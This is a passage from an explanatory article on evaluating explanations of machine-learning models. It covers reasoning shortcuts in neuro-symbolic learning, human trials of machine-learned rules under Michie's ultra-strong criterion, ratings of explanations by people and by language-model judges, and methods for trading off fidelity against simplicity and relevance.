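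Gaps in the training data create more shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 determines how the network must read 5, which then determines 3 and 4 through the sums they share with 5, and 3 determines 2.

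A solver can look for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give the solver the rules, exclude the intended reading of the symbols, and have it search for any other reading that satisfies the rules. Checking only for swaps of two symbols would miss some shortcuts. If the rules require three symbols to follow the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0, no swap satisfies them, but reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 does.

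The solver found one shortcut for XOR and 35 for a digit-addition task with restricted training data. For each of two driving tasks, it reached the search limit of 10,000 shortcuts in about half a second. Takemura and colleagues represented the driving tasks with only a few invented cases, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts.

### Label accuracy and symbol accuracy side by side

Networks don't necessarily learn a shortcut just because one exists. In 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model to compute the XOR of three bits, using every combination of bits. They kept only the models that predicted the labels almost perfectly, and all of those had learned a shortcut. When they made the models process each bit separately, none did. Swapping 0s and 1s preserves the XOR of two bits but changes the XOR of three, because with three bits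 it turns an odd number of ones into an even number.

Separate processing was not enough in harder tasks. In one, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones, so a model could swap even and odd digits without changing the sums. In another, the models received three pairs of digits and had to output their sum, product or both. The driving task used real road scenes, with 21 symbols and four possible actions.

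The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of actual instances a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. A perfect score is 100. The digit results come from a method that penalises a network for breaking the rules, and the driving results come from one that uses the rules to compute the answer.

| Task | Training | Label F1 | Symbol F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd pairs | labels only | 99.3 | 0.2 |
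| Even and odd pairs | with reconstruction of the images | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd pairs | with some symbol labels | 99.3 | 21.5 |
| Even and odd pairs | with both | 99.3 | 61.5 |
| Three pairs | sum only | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Three pairs | product only | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Three pairs | sum and product | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | with symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

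Random guessing would get about a tenth of the digits right, so a symbol score near zero means that the network consistently classifies digits as other digits. The label scores don't reveal this. In the driving task, choosing by label score would even favor the model with the worse symbols. The symbol labels for that task were also flawed, since many scenes in which the car could turn left lacked the symbols that would justify the turn.

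### What the remedies can and cannot fix

Labelling some of the symbols is the most direct remedy. For XOR with separate reading, one labelled image rules out the swap. But on one of two driving tasks, the repair program that Takemura and colleagues tested had to fix the meaning of all 21 symbols. On the other, no repair they tried succeeded.

Another version needs only a few labelled examples, which it compares with the inputs. For example, a sum of 10 fits nine pairs of digits, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to determine which pair the images resemble. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) also compares inputs with labelled examples. This approach requires inputs with the same symbol to form clusters in the network's internal representation. According to the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues,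 the approach has removed all shortcuts on tasks with digits and simple shapes, but not on driving tasks.

Training on several tasks that share symbols worked very well for sums and products, but the examples matter too. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 changes neither the sum nor the product of the pair 4, 5. The overview is therefore wrong to say that the sums and products of the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2 leave only the correct reading. To rule out the swap, at least one of the two digits also has to appear in a different pair.

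Reconstruction requires the model to redraw the image from its symbols. This penalises a network that merges two digits into one symbol, but a network that swaps 0 and 1 loses no information and can redraw the images perfectly. Requiring a different symbol for each digit has the same limitation. In Takemura and colleagues' tests, this requirement cut the number of shortcuts in the restricted addition task from 35 to one, but did not remove the XOR swap.

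Another idea is to let the network choose its symbols and name them afterwards. Renaming can fix symbols that the network has swapped, but it can't separate concepts that the network has merged into one symbol. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, use the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. A network can replace every even digit with 0 and every odd digit with 1 and always answer correctly, but renaming its symbols won't distinguish a 3 from a 7. The paper also reports that even combinations of remedies often fail for models that learn their rules as well as their symbols.

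If shortcuts remain, a model can at least express uncertainty about the affected symbols. One method trains several networks in a way that favors different shortcuts, then averages their answers. If half of the networks swap 0 and 1, the average gives each digit a probability of 50%, so users can see that they shouldn't trust it and where symbol labels would help most. However, the model has to treat the two digits jointly. For the images 1 and 0, it should give 50% each to the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it treats the digits as independent, it gives 25% to each of the four possible pairs, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so half the probability goes to the wrong label.

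Some recent methods report symbol scores that are higher than their networks achieve alone. On digit addition, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports a symbol F1 of 91.5, compared with 21 to 26 for four existing methods. That score includes a decoding step with a built-in preference against swapping the positions of the two digits. The network's own symbols score only 49.8, so an explanation based on them would still often be wrong.

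### Predicates that a learner invents

Inductive logic programming (ILP) has a related problem when the background knowledge lacks a useful term. Some ILP systems then invent a predicate, a new symbol that appears in neither the examples nor the background knowledge. Cropper and Dumančić discuss a case in which the invented symbol means "parent". If `mother(X, Y)` means that X is the mother of Y, the learned program might be:

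```
grandparent(X, Y) :- inv(X, Z), inv(Z, Y).
inv(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
inv(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
```

The system supplies only the placeholder name `inv`, so the reader has to work out what it means. This is easier than interpreting a network's symbol because the program includes a definition. Predictions alone would not determine the meaning. If the learner reversed the arguments of `inv` throughout, the program would find the same grandparents, but `inv` would mean "child" instead of "parent".

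A familiar name can hide an error in the definition. Suppose all the grandparents in the training examples were mothers of mothers. The learner could then leave out the last line and still fit every example. Someone who read only the first line would probably call `inv` "parent", and would be wrong about every father. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to suggest names for such predicates. This saves work, but the suggested names still need checking. A reader can list cases where the ordinary word applies and see whether the definition covers them. Here, one father and his child would expose the error.

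### Running the test

An evaluator of a neuro-symbolic model can start by running the solver, which requires the rules and a list of the symbol combinations in the training data, but no images. If the solver finds no other reading of the symbols that gives the right labels, nearly perfect label accuracy is good evidence that the symbols are right too, as long as the network is under the same restrictions that were used in the solver.

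If the solver finds a shortcut, the evaluator needs symbol labels for a sample of new inputs. People should label the sample without seeing the model's symbols. For each true value of a symbol, the evaluator then counts how often the network reports each possible value. A few images are enough to reveal a complete swap, but showing that a symbol's error rate is below about 1% takes around 300 random images without a mistake. The evaluator should also add cases that separate symbols the network might confuse, such as a pedestrian at a green light and a red light on an empty road. If pedestrians and red lights appear only together in the sample, a network that reports both symbols whenever it detects either one gets a perfect score.

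Models trained on images and text could supply the labels more cheaply, but according to the 2025 overview they can misidentify even basic visual concepts, so people should check some of the labels.

An evaluator with no symbol labels can train several networks and compare their symbols. If the networks disagree, some of the symbols must be wrong, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because training may favour the same shortcut every time. It is often more informative to use the symbols in a different rule. A network that reads 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 still gets every XOR right, but if the rule is changed to addition, it gives 2 as the sum of two zeros. This test requires correct answers for the new rule, but no symbol labels.

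## Testing whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can pass every check described so far and still not help its reader. Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires evidence that people who learn a machine's rules then perform better than people who studied only the data. For thirty years nobody documented such a test, mainly because researchers had no measurable definition of understanding a rule.

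### From a reading test to a score

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning – Comprehensibility of Programs Learned with ILP* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) models its definition of comprehensibility on school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it, some of which require an inference. In the paper's version, the reader gets a logic program instead of a passage. One sample program has the same rules for grandparents as Cropper and Dumančić's example, but it calls the main relation `p`, so the name doesn't reveal the meaning. It also states that John is Mary's father and that Mary is Harry's mother. The reader must decide whether `p` holds between John and Harry, which it does. A reader can work through the rules one at a time, or notice that `p` means "grandparent" and answer at once.

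A program's comprehensibility for a given population is the average accuracy with which people from that population apply it from memory to new, randomly drawn cases after studying it briefly.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned Michie's comparison into a subtraction. Write E for the examples and M(E) for what the machine learned from them:

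explanatory effect = C(people given an explanation of M(E)) − C(people given only E)

C is the average accuracy on new cases. If people score 60% after studying the examples and 72% when they also get the explanation, the effect is 12 percentage points. The explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. The same explanation can benefit one population and harm another.

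### Designing a trial

The designer of a trial first has to decide what counts as a right answer. Michie's criterion concerns performance on the task, so a trial based on it compares people's answers with the truth. A trial of whether people understand a model should instead compare their answers with the model's outputs. Someone who has mastered the triage model's rule, "refer if T, or if F and C", predicts the model perfectly but makes the right referral decision for only 98% of the hospital's patients.

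Tests of how well people predict a model are easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took four precautions:

1. Test people on different cases from the ones explained, because an explanation can give away the answer.
2. Measure how well people do with the same examples but no explanations.
3. Include as many cases that the model gets wrong as cases that it gets right.
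4. Require a prediction for every case.

Without the third precaution, a doctor who had never seen the triage model could predict 98% of its decisions just by giving the medically correct answer. If half the test cases are patients whom the model wrongly refers, that doctor scores 50%.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) shows why the fourth matters. A language model stood in for the user and could decline to predict. In one condition, explanations raised the share of all cases it predicted correctly from 54% to 65%. Most of this gain came from attempting more cases (86% instead of 74%), since its accuracy on the cases it attempted rose only from 73% to 76%.

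A trial also needs enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of δ with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about 12.4σ²/δ² participants, where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planned for groups of 50, enough to detect an improvement of 8.6 percentage points if σ were 17.3 points. In one group, σ was actually 23.7 points. If both groups varied that much, the smallest improvement that groups of 50 could detect with the same reliability would be about 12 points. Many trials of explanations have fewer participants.

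### A rule that students could apply but not find

For their main experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the "grandparent" relation as a problem in an invented chemistry so that participants wouldn't recognise it. An ILP system called Metagol learned the rules from a few positive and negative examples. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. One group tried to find the rules from the same examples, took a test, then saw Metagol's rules and took another test. The other group saw the rules straight away.

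| Group | Score after the examples only | Score after seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 22 students who first looked for the rules | 1.76 out of 7 | 5.24 out of 7 |
| 21 students who got the rules at once | – | 4.33 out of 7 |

Only one student found the correct rules. The averages leave out this student, who had full marks on both tests. Including this student would raise the average of 1.76 to about 2.0, so the difference between the groups would be about 2.3 questions, or 33 percentage points.

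Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so a student who guessed on those would have scored about 2.5 points. The students without the rules scored less than that, probably because many chose "don't know". Some of the gain may therefore have come from students being more willing to answer when they had the rules. But guessing can't account for scores of 4.33 and 5.24, so the students had learned something from the rules that almost none of them could find alone.

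An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 78 students, tested which rules are hard to understand. The students had the most trouble with "ancestor", and only 32 identified its meaning. Its definition is short but refers to itself, so the reader has to apply it repeatedly. Students who could name a relation correctly also answered more questions about it. Splitting a definition with an invented predicate didn't help in general.

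### When explaining a game helps and when it harms

Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether a correct explanation could also make people worse at a task. They began with noughts and crosses, but three trials showed no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the explanations seemed to overwhelm a group of middle-school pupils. So the researchers disguised the game as one about three islands, each with three territories that contain resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses.

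A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is free. An ILP system learned three rules, which amount to the following:

- **Win in one move:** make a move that wins.
- **Win in two:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **Win in three:** make a move that gives you one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

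Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on others, and were then tested on rotated or mirrored versions of the first 15. During training, everyone was told which moves were right, but only half the participants also got explanations in words and pictures. The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. Explanations made no observable difference to winning in one move. They helped people win in two moves (p = 0.028) but made them worse at winning in three (p = 0.005).

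Ai and colleagues account for this pattern with a cognitive window, a development of what Michie had called the human window. It has two conditions:

1. An explanation is harmful if the space of possible rules it belongs to is larger than people can search.
2. An explanation has no benefit if applying it takes at least as much mental effort as solving the problem with only the basic concepts.

For the first condition, they estimate the largest searchable space as mⁿp^((1+j)n). Here m is the number of rule templates, p is the number of predicates, j is the maximum number of conditions in a clause, and n is the number of clauses people can take in. In the game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2.

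| Clauses | Possible rules | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | estimated limit for the online workers |
| 4 | about 1 million | estimated limit for a group of university students |
| 7 | about 34 billion | the rule for winning in three |

For the second condition, they add up the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. A board with nine cells counts as ten symbols, one for each cell and one for the board. Counting pairs saves effort when a player wants to win in two moves, because the player doesn't have to imagine the opponent's replies. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because people already look for a winning move.

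The window fits the results, but the trial was a weak test of it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four clauses from strategies that participants in the same experiments wrote down, so the limits weren't independent predictions. The trial tested each condition with only one rule. After a standard correction for testing three rules, the harm would still be significant but the benefit would not. The 13 university students showed no significant effect either way.

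### Generated explanations for finding faults

In these trials, experts had to write templates for turning logic programs into readable English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, a 2025 paper with almost the same title as the first study, reports an attempt to automate this step. An ILP system learned a strategy for finding faults in circuits, and several language models translated and summarised the programs. Three language models, including the two that had written the summaries, then scored the results.

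Each circuit has one faulty gate. A person can add power at a test point and see whether the bulb lights up, which divides the gates into those that may be faulty and those that must be working. The best first test splits the possible faults as evenly as it can. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, the expected information from a test is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The researchers scored participants by how much information their chosen test would give, scaled so that the best available test scored 1. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives 0.54 bits.

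The study had 150 participants, and the analysis included 144 of them. Of these, 40 studied only the examples, 62 also got the generated explanations, and 42 got short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose tests in three domains: circuits, water pipes with a blockage, and searches for a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly in any domain (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

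An unplanned analysis gave a more encouraging result for expert explanations. Among the 56 people who did well on the first item, those with expert explanations chose better circuit tests than those with only examples (p = 0.046) or with generated explanations (p = 0.038). The differences were large, about one standard deviation, but each group had only about 19 people, and both p-values are close to the usual cutoff of 0.05. The result provides a good hypothesis for another trial, but it doesn't establish that expert explanations work.

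The researchers say the generated explanations failed because they were too complex. The experts explained how to choose a test in three sentences, while the generated text introduced four named strategies and then five steps for applying them.

One generated explanation also appears to be wrong. Participants read that if the bulb lights up, the gates that get power only from the test point must be working, while the others may be faulty. Suppose a bulb needs power from two branches, and it lights up when someone adds power at the end of the first. Every gate in the second branch must then be working, but the explanation classes those gates as possibly faulty because they don't get their power from the test point. The researchers had checked this text and believed it was correct. The trial can't show whether the explanations failed because they were too complicated or because one of them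 was wrong.

### Ratings by people

Asking people to rate an explanation is faster and less expensive than testing whether they can use it, but the ratings may not reflect how well they perform. Hase and Bansal compared ratings with performance by having 32 students predict how two models would classify film reviews and people's incomes, with the help of five explanation methods. Few methods clearly helped. The largest improvement was 11 percentage points, for LIME on the income data. Students rated a combination of four methods among the best, but it produced no clear improvement. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so the ratings may have been unrelated to accuracy. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports that explanations did not help people predict the output of even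 linear models, although participants could edit inputs and watch the output change.

Baer and colleagues found a condition under which ratings were somewhat informative. In their experiment, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves. The correct answer depended on whether a certain part of the curve was a peak or a valley, and a coloured highlight marked where to look. The researchers varied whether the highlight overlapped that part completely or only partly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

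| Overlap | Average accuracy | Participants who said they understood the AI | Participants who described the real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% | 14 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% | 2 of 48 |

When the overlap was 55%, more than a third of participants said they understood the AI, though the group did little better than chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the overlap was complete, and the correlations were weak to moderate (r = 0.28 to 0.43). At an overlap of 85%, where average accuracy was 62.5%, most of the correlations were close to zero. Ratings are therefore least useful when an explanation is partly wrong, which readers usually can't detect.

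Ratings and performance sometimes agree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who received a language model's explanations gave the highest ratings for understanding and clarity, and they answered 72.5% of questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for those with expert explanations and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's predictions. But this experiment measured how well people answered with the AI's support, while the trials based on Michie's criterion measured what people could do afterwards without it. People may be better at judging whether an explanation is helping them now than whether they have learned from it.

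Longer explanations also got higher ratings in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), both from people (correlation 0.46 between word count and rating) and from language models (0.51). Some of Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiments showed a similar preference for longer rules. This preference is a problem if the extra length makes an explanation harder to use.

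### Ratings by language models

Language models can rate thousands of explanations cheaply and repeatably. *XAI-Arena* (2026) argues for using them as judges, citing studies in which their ratings correlated moderately to strongly with people's. But agreement with people's ratings is weak evidence of usefulness if those ratings don't reflect what people have learned.

The judges in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* made two kinds of mistake. First, they preferred the generated explanations to hand-written templates from the earlier game study and from a study of sorting, although those templates had helped people with some tasks. Nobody tested the generated explanations of the game or of sorting on people, so there is no direct comparison of how much each kind helped. Second, the three judges gave high scores of 6, 8 and 9 to a false explanation, apparently because it was clear and well organised.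 Its method was to count the gates before and after each test point along one path to the bulb, which fails when a circuit branches.

In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), judges largely agreed with people about whether an explanation of a software failure identified the cause and suggested what to do, but agreed less about whether it was brief enough. People also disagreed with one another about brevity.

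*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that judges' ratings of an explanation depend on how the question is worded. Three judges, GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, read explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations that would get the request approved from those that wouldn't, with an AUC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. When the judges were asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the AUC rose to 0.97 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.92 for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 0.67 for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers could tell which judges were reliable because they had an exact way to check the outcome.

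It therefore makes sense to ask a judge for predictions that someone can verify, and to verify some of them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) instead trains a program on the explanations and tests whether it can do the user's task. The paper also compares the program's results with people's on two tasks, using 80 participants for each. If such a program fails, the explanations probably lack the necessary information. If it succeeds, people may still fail, because the program doesn't have the limited memory that the cognitive window describes. These methods can help researchers choose which explanations to test on people, but they can't replace those tests.

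### What a good score can hide

A false explanation can score higher than a true one if it is easier to apply. Suppose people who learn the exact triage rule misapply it in 5% of cases, while people who learn "refer if T" never misapply it. On randomly chosen patients, the first group predicts 95% of the model's decisions and the second 98%. If the trial scores people on correct referrals instead, the second group gets 100%, even though its rule misdescribes the model.

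People can also predict well without knowing the rule. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the participants who saw fully correct highlights predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly. Twelve of them described the real rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

Checking that an explanation is faithful before testing it on people removes much of this problem. The trial should also include many cases on which rival rules disagree. If half the cases are patients whom the triage model wrongly refers, "refer if T" scores 50%, while the exact rule still scores about 95%. Asking participants to state the rule in their own words is a further check.

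A more basic objection is that the result depends on who takes part and what they have to do. The students in the 2018 experiment knew Prolog, so their success is weak evidence that nurses could use the same rules. And if people already do a task well, as with noughts and crosses, even an excellent explanation can't improve their performance much. But comprehensibility is already defined for a particular population. The practical answer is to test the people who will use the explanation, on the task they will use it for. King similarly argues that, with AI systems for science, different scientists may need different explanations of the same discovery.

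### Models that know more than people

The cognitive window suggests that some models may have no explanation that people can use. A model could outperform every human because it relies on rules too large for anyone to take in. Ai and colleagues leave open how to show that something is unexplainable, since a failed trial might only mean that the explanation was badly written.

One reply is to teach in smaller steps. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background to sort objects by weight with a balance scale. People who learned to merge two ordered rows before learning to sort became better at sorting than those who learned to sort first. Some participants rediscovered strategies that divide a large sorting problem into smaller ones. Shapiro relied on the same idea when he divided a chess ending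 into nine small problems.

Chess also provides the best evidence about superhuman models. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games, yet *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its network. A superhuman model can therefore share concepts with people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's play that were missing from human games. They kept those that another program could learn, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four became better at finding the moves it would choose in such positions.

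This is encouraging, but it involved only four of the world's best players, and the researchers compared each player's performance with that same player's earlier performance. The researchers had also discarded concepts that another program couldn't learn, which removed the ones most likely to be beyond people. The grandmasters learned from examples, without a stated rule. People can learn some of a superhuman model's concepts, but it remains unclear whether anyone can put those concepts into words that a weaker player could use.

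## Choosing when several explanations pass or the criteria conflict

The explanation that people find easiest to use may not be the most faithful. The rule "refer if T" is shorter and medically sounder than the triage model's exact rule, "refer if T, or if F and C", but it matches the model in only seven of the eight rows. Someone who can give a doctor only one of these rules has to decide whether matching the eighth row is worth two extra literals.

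### Ways to combine the criteria

Thresholds for each criterion are easy to state, but several explanations may meet them all, or none may. Iser (2024), in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*, suggests using thresholds to cut a long list of provably correct explanations to a readable length. A solver can also optimise several criteria at once.

A weighted sum lets a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another. If each literal lowers the score by c, "refer if T" scores 7/8 − c and the exact rule scores 1 − 3c, so the exact rule scores higher only if c is below 0.0625. That limit depends on the cases used to measure fidelity. Among the hospital's patients, "refer if T" has a fidelity of 98%, so the exact rule scores higher only if c is below 0.01.

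Bayes' rule multiplies a rule's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data (here, the model's outputs) under that rule. Suppose each output has a 10% chance of departing from the rule. The fifth row has a probability of 0.9 under the exact rule and 0.1 under "refer if T", so the exact rule's likelihood is nine times as high. But if each literal divides the prior by six, as it did under description length, the exact rule's two extra literals make its prior 36 times smaller, and "refer if T" is four times as probable overall. More data can reverse this. If the sample includes two patients with a fever, a cough and a negative test, the exact rule's likelihood is 81 times as high, which outweighs its smaller prior.

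I. J. Good's explicativity gives the prior less weight. Srinivasan and colleagues write it as log L + γ log P, where L is the likelihood, P is the prior and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 1/2, the penalty for the two extra literals falls from a factor of 36 to a factor of 6. The exact rule's likelihood is higher by a factor of 9, so it now scores higher overall.

A dictionary ordering ranks explanations by the first criterion and uses the second only to break ties. If fidelity comes first, the exact rule ranks first however large the penalty per literal.

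| Method | Setting | Choice on the eight rows |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | fidelity of at least 85%, at most three literals | both rules pass |
| Thresholds | fidelity of at least 90%, at most two literals | neither rule passes |
| Weighted sum | 0.05 per literal | exact rule, 0.85 to 0.825 |
| Weighted sum | 0.1 per literal | "refer if T", 0.775 to 0.7 |
| Bayes' rule | prior divided by six per literal | "refer if T", 4 to 1 |
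| Explicativity | the same prior, γ = 1/2 | exact rule, 9 to 6 |
| Dictionary ordering | fidelity first | exact rule |

A dictionary ordering, which compares fidelity first and length only to break ties, doesn't require deciding how much fidelity an extra literal is worth, but it lets a trivial difference in fidelity decide. Treating fidelities within three percentage points as tied can produce a cycle. Suppose explanations A, B and C, listed from shortest to longest, have fidelities of 96%, 98% and 100%. A beats B and B beats C because each pair is tied and the shorter explanation wins, but C beats A on fidelity. A safer rule is to keep every explanation within three points of the highest fidelity and choose the shortest of those, which here is B.

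### Relevance rankings on seven chemistry datasets

Srinivasan and colleagues rank explanations by fidelity and break ties by relevance to the domain. They avoid Bayes' rule because they see no obvious way to turn a chemist's opinion about relevance into a probability. They also considered preferring an explanation only if it is at least as good on both criteria, but that usually leaves many pairs unranked.

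Their neural networks predict properties of molecules, such as whether they cause mutations or cancer. The inputs are yes-or-no features defined in logic, for example whether a molecule has a seven-membered ring connected to a lactone ring. To explain a prediction, the method works as follows:

1. Find the molecule's neighbours, which are training molecules that differ from it in at most five features.
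2. Search for combinations of the molecule's features that best reproduce the network's predictions for those neighbours.
3. Among the combinations with the highest fidelity, choose the most relevant.

The relevance rankings came from one expert, R. D. King. For cancer, King ranked atoms and bonds lowest (1), then functional groups and rings (2), known warning signs of carcinogenicity (3), and the results of genetic tests (4). An explanation's relevance is the interval from its least to its most relevant part. An explanation that uses only genetic tests, [4, 4], ranks above one that mixes them with atoms, [1, 4]. Neither [1, 4] nor [2, 3] ranks above the other.

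| Dataset | Network accuracy | Average number of neighbours | Fidelity | Share of choices that relevance changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 91% | 5 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Cancer | 68% | 3 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Toxicity (DssTox) | 70% | 19 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: amine | 89% | 9 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: choline | 81% | 14 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Alzheimer's drugs: scop | 82% | 8 | 0.89 | 0.27 |
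| Alzheimer's drugs: toxic | 93% | 12 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Relevance made no difference on DssTox because King gave everything in it the same rank. The Alzheimer's data had two ranks, and the mutation and cancer data had at least four. Srinivasan and colleagues conjecture that relevance matters more when there are more ranks. But the mutation and cancer data also had the fewest neighbours. When there are only three to five molecules to match, many explanations probably tie on fidelity, so the second criterion decides more often.

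A fidelity of 0.99 is also less impressive when neighbourhoods are small, especially since the researchers scored each explanation on the same neighbours they had used to choose it. When they allowed neighbours to differ in up to ten features, the average neighbourhood grew to between 20 and 83 molecules, and fidelity fell to between 0.83 and 0.97.

Regrouping an explanation's features can improve its relevance score even though the rule gives exactly the same outputs. One explanation for a cancer prediction had five features and the interval [1, 4]. Moving a feature about genetic tests into its own group added the interval [4, 4], which counts as an improvement. Regrouping may help a reader, since King had complained that learned hypotheses often "mix apples and oranges", but it adds no evidence. The effect was rare in the small neighbourhoods but occurred in 36% of the cancer explanations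 in the larger ones.

The last column of the table shows how often the ranking changed the choice, but not whether the new choice was better. Srinivasan and colleagues say that using an expert's preferences does not ensure that even the expert will understand the result, and they leave testing this to later work. They report only that the expert correctly identified the class of one molecule from its explanation.

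### When the model has learned something false

Using a ranking only to break ties can't make an explanation less faithful. But if a model has learned something false, a faithful explanation must contradict a correct theory of the domain. For example, every rule that matches the triage model in all eight rows wrongly refers the patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test, so no explanation of the whole model can be both completely faithful and medically correct.

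A weighted sum can hide this conflict. Suppose an evaluator adds an explanation's fidelity to the share of rows on which it agrees with medicine. "Refer if T" scores 7/8 + 8/8 and the exact rule scores 8/8 + 7/8, so they tie. If the evaluator breaks the tie by choosing the shorter explanation, the doctor gets "refer if T", which is medically sensible but leaves out the model's only mistake.

Iser argues that agreement with background knowledge is the wrong criterion for judging an exact explanation. If a provably correct explanation conflicts with what experts know, the model does too, which makes the criterion a test of the model. The argument doesn't apply to tools like LIME, whose explanations can conflict with medical knowledge because they describe the model incorrectly. It also depends on a correct translation of the model into logic, which Iser says needs its own verification.

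Even a dictionary ordering with fidelity first can hide a fault. For the patient with all three features, "positive test" and "fever and cough" are both provably sufficient, so they tie on fidelity, and a relevance ranking would choose "positive test". That is a true and medically sound reason for the referral, but a developer who saw only that explanation would not learn that the model also treats a fever and a cough as sufficient for referral.

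### Debugging, science and notices

Which criterion to relax depends on what the explanation is for. In debugging, it should be agreement with domain knowledge, because developers need to see the explanations that experts would find least acceptable. Among equally faithful explanations, it therefore makes sense to reverse the relevance ranking and show "fever and cough" first. Developers can also accept a longer rule if the fault is in the extra condition.

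Scientists want to explain the world, so they can give up some faithfulness to the model. A physicist can reasonably replace the 0.9967 in AI-Descartes's formula for orbits with the theory's 1, which turns a description of the fitted formula into a claim about orbits. If the difference is too large to be explained by rounding, researchers shouldn't automatically prefer the theory. Iser proposes a cycle in which researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis, test it by experiment and train the next model on the new data.

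A notice to someone affected by a decision can be incomplete, but it should be faithful. If a lender replaces the reason its model used with a more respectable one, the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong thing and will have no grounds to challenge the real reason. If the lender cannot defend the real reason, it should change the decision. A letter has room for only a few reasons, so the lender can choose the true ones that the applicant is best able to check or act on. Likewise, the hospital should tell the patient with a negative test that the fever and cough led to the referral. A doctor who reads the notice may object, which could spare the patient an unnecessary appointment.

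People's habits of choosing explanations don't settle these cases, because different habits can point to different explanations. Iser cites research showing that people like explanations that apply to many situations but also tend to pick out unusual events. For the patient with all three features, the first habit favours "positive test", which covers four of the eight rows, and the second favours "fever and cough", which covers two.

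### Signs of truth or matters of convenience

Two general accounts of good explanations disagree about why one should prefer some criteria to others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with two groups of researchers who proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same neural network. They first require a valid explanation, which must be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a step-by-step causal chain and make testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations by their virtues, properties they regard as signs of truth.

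They consider three virtues the most important. One is simplicity. Another is fruitfulness, meaning success in predicting data that nobody had when the explanation was made. The third is being hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

log(accuracy) − complexity

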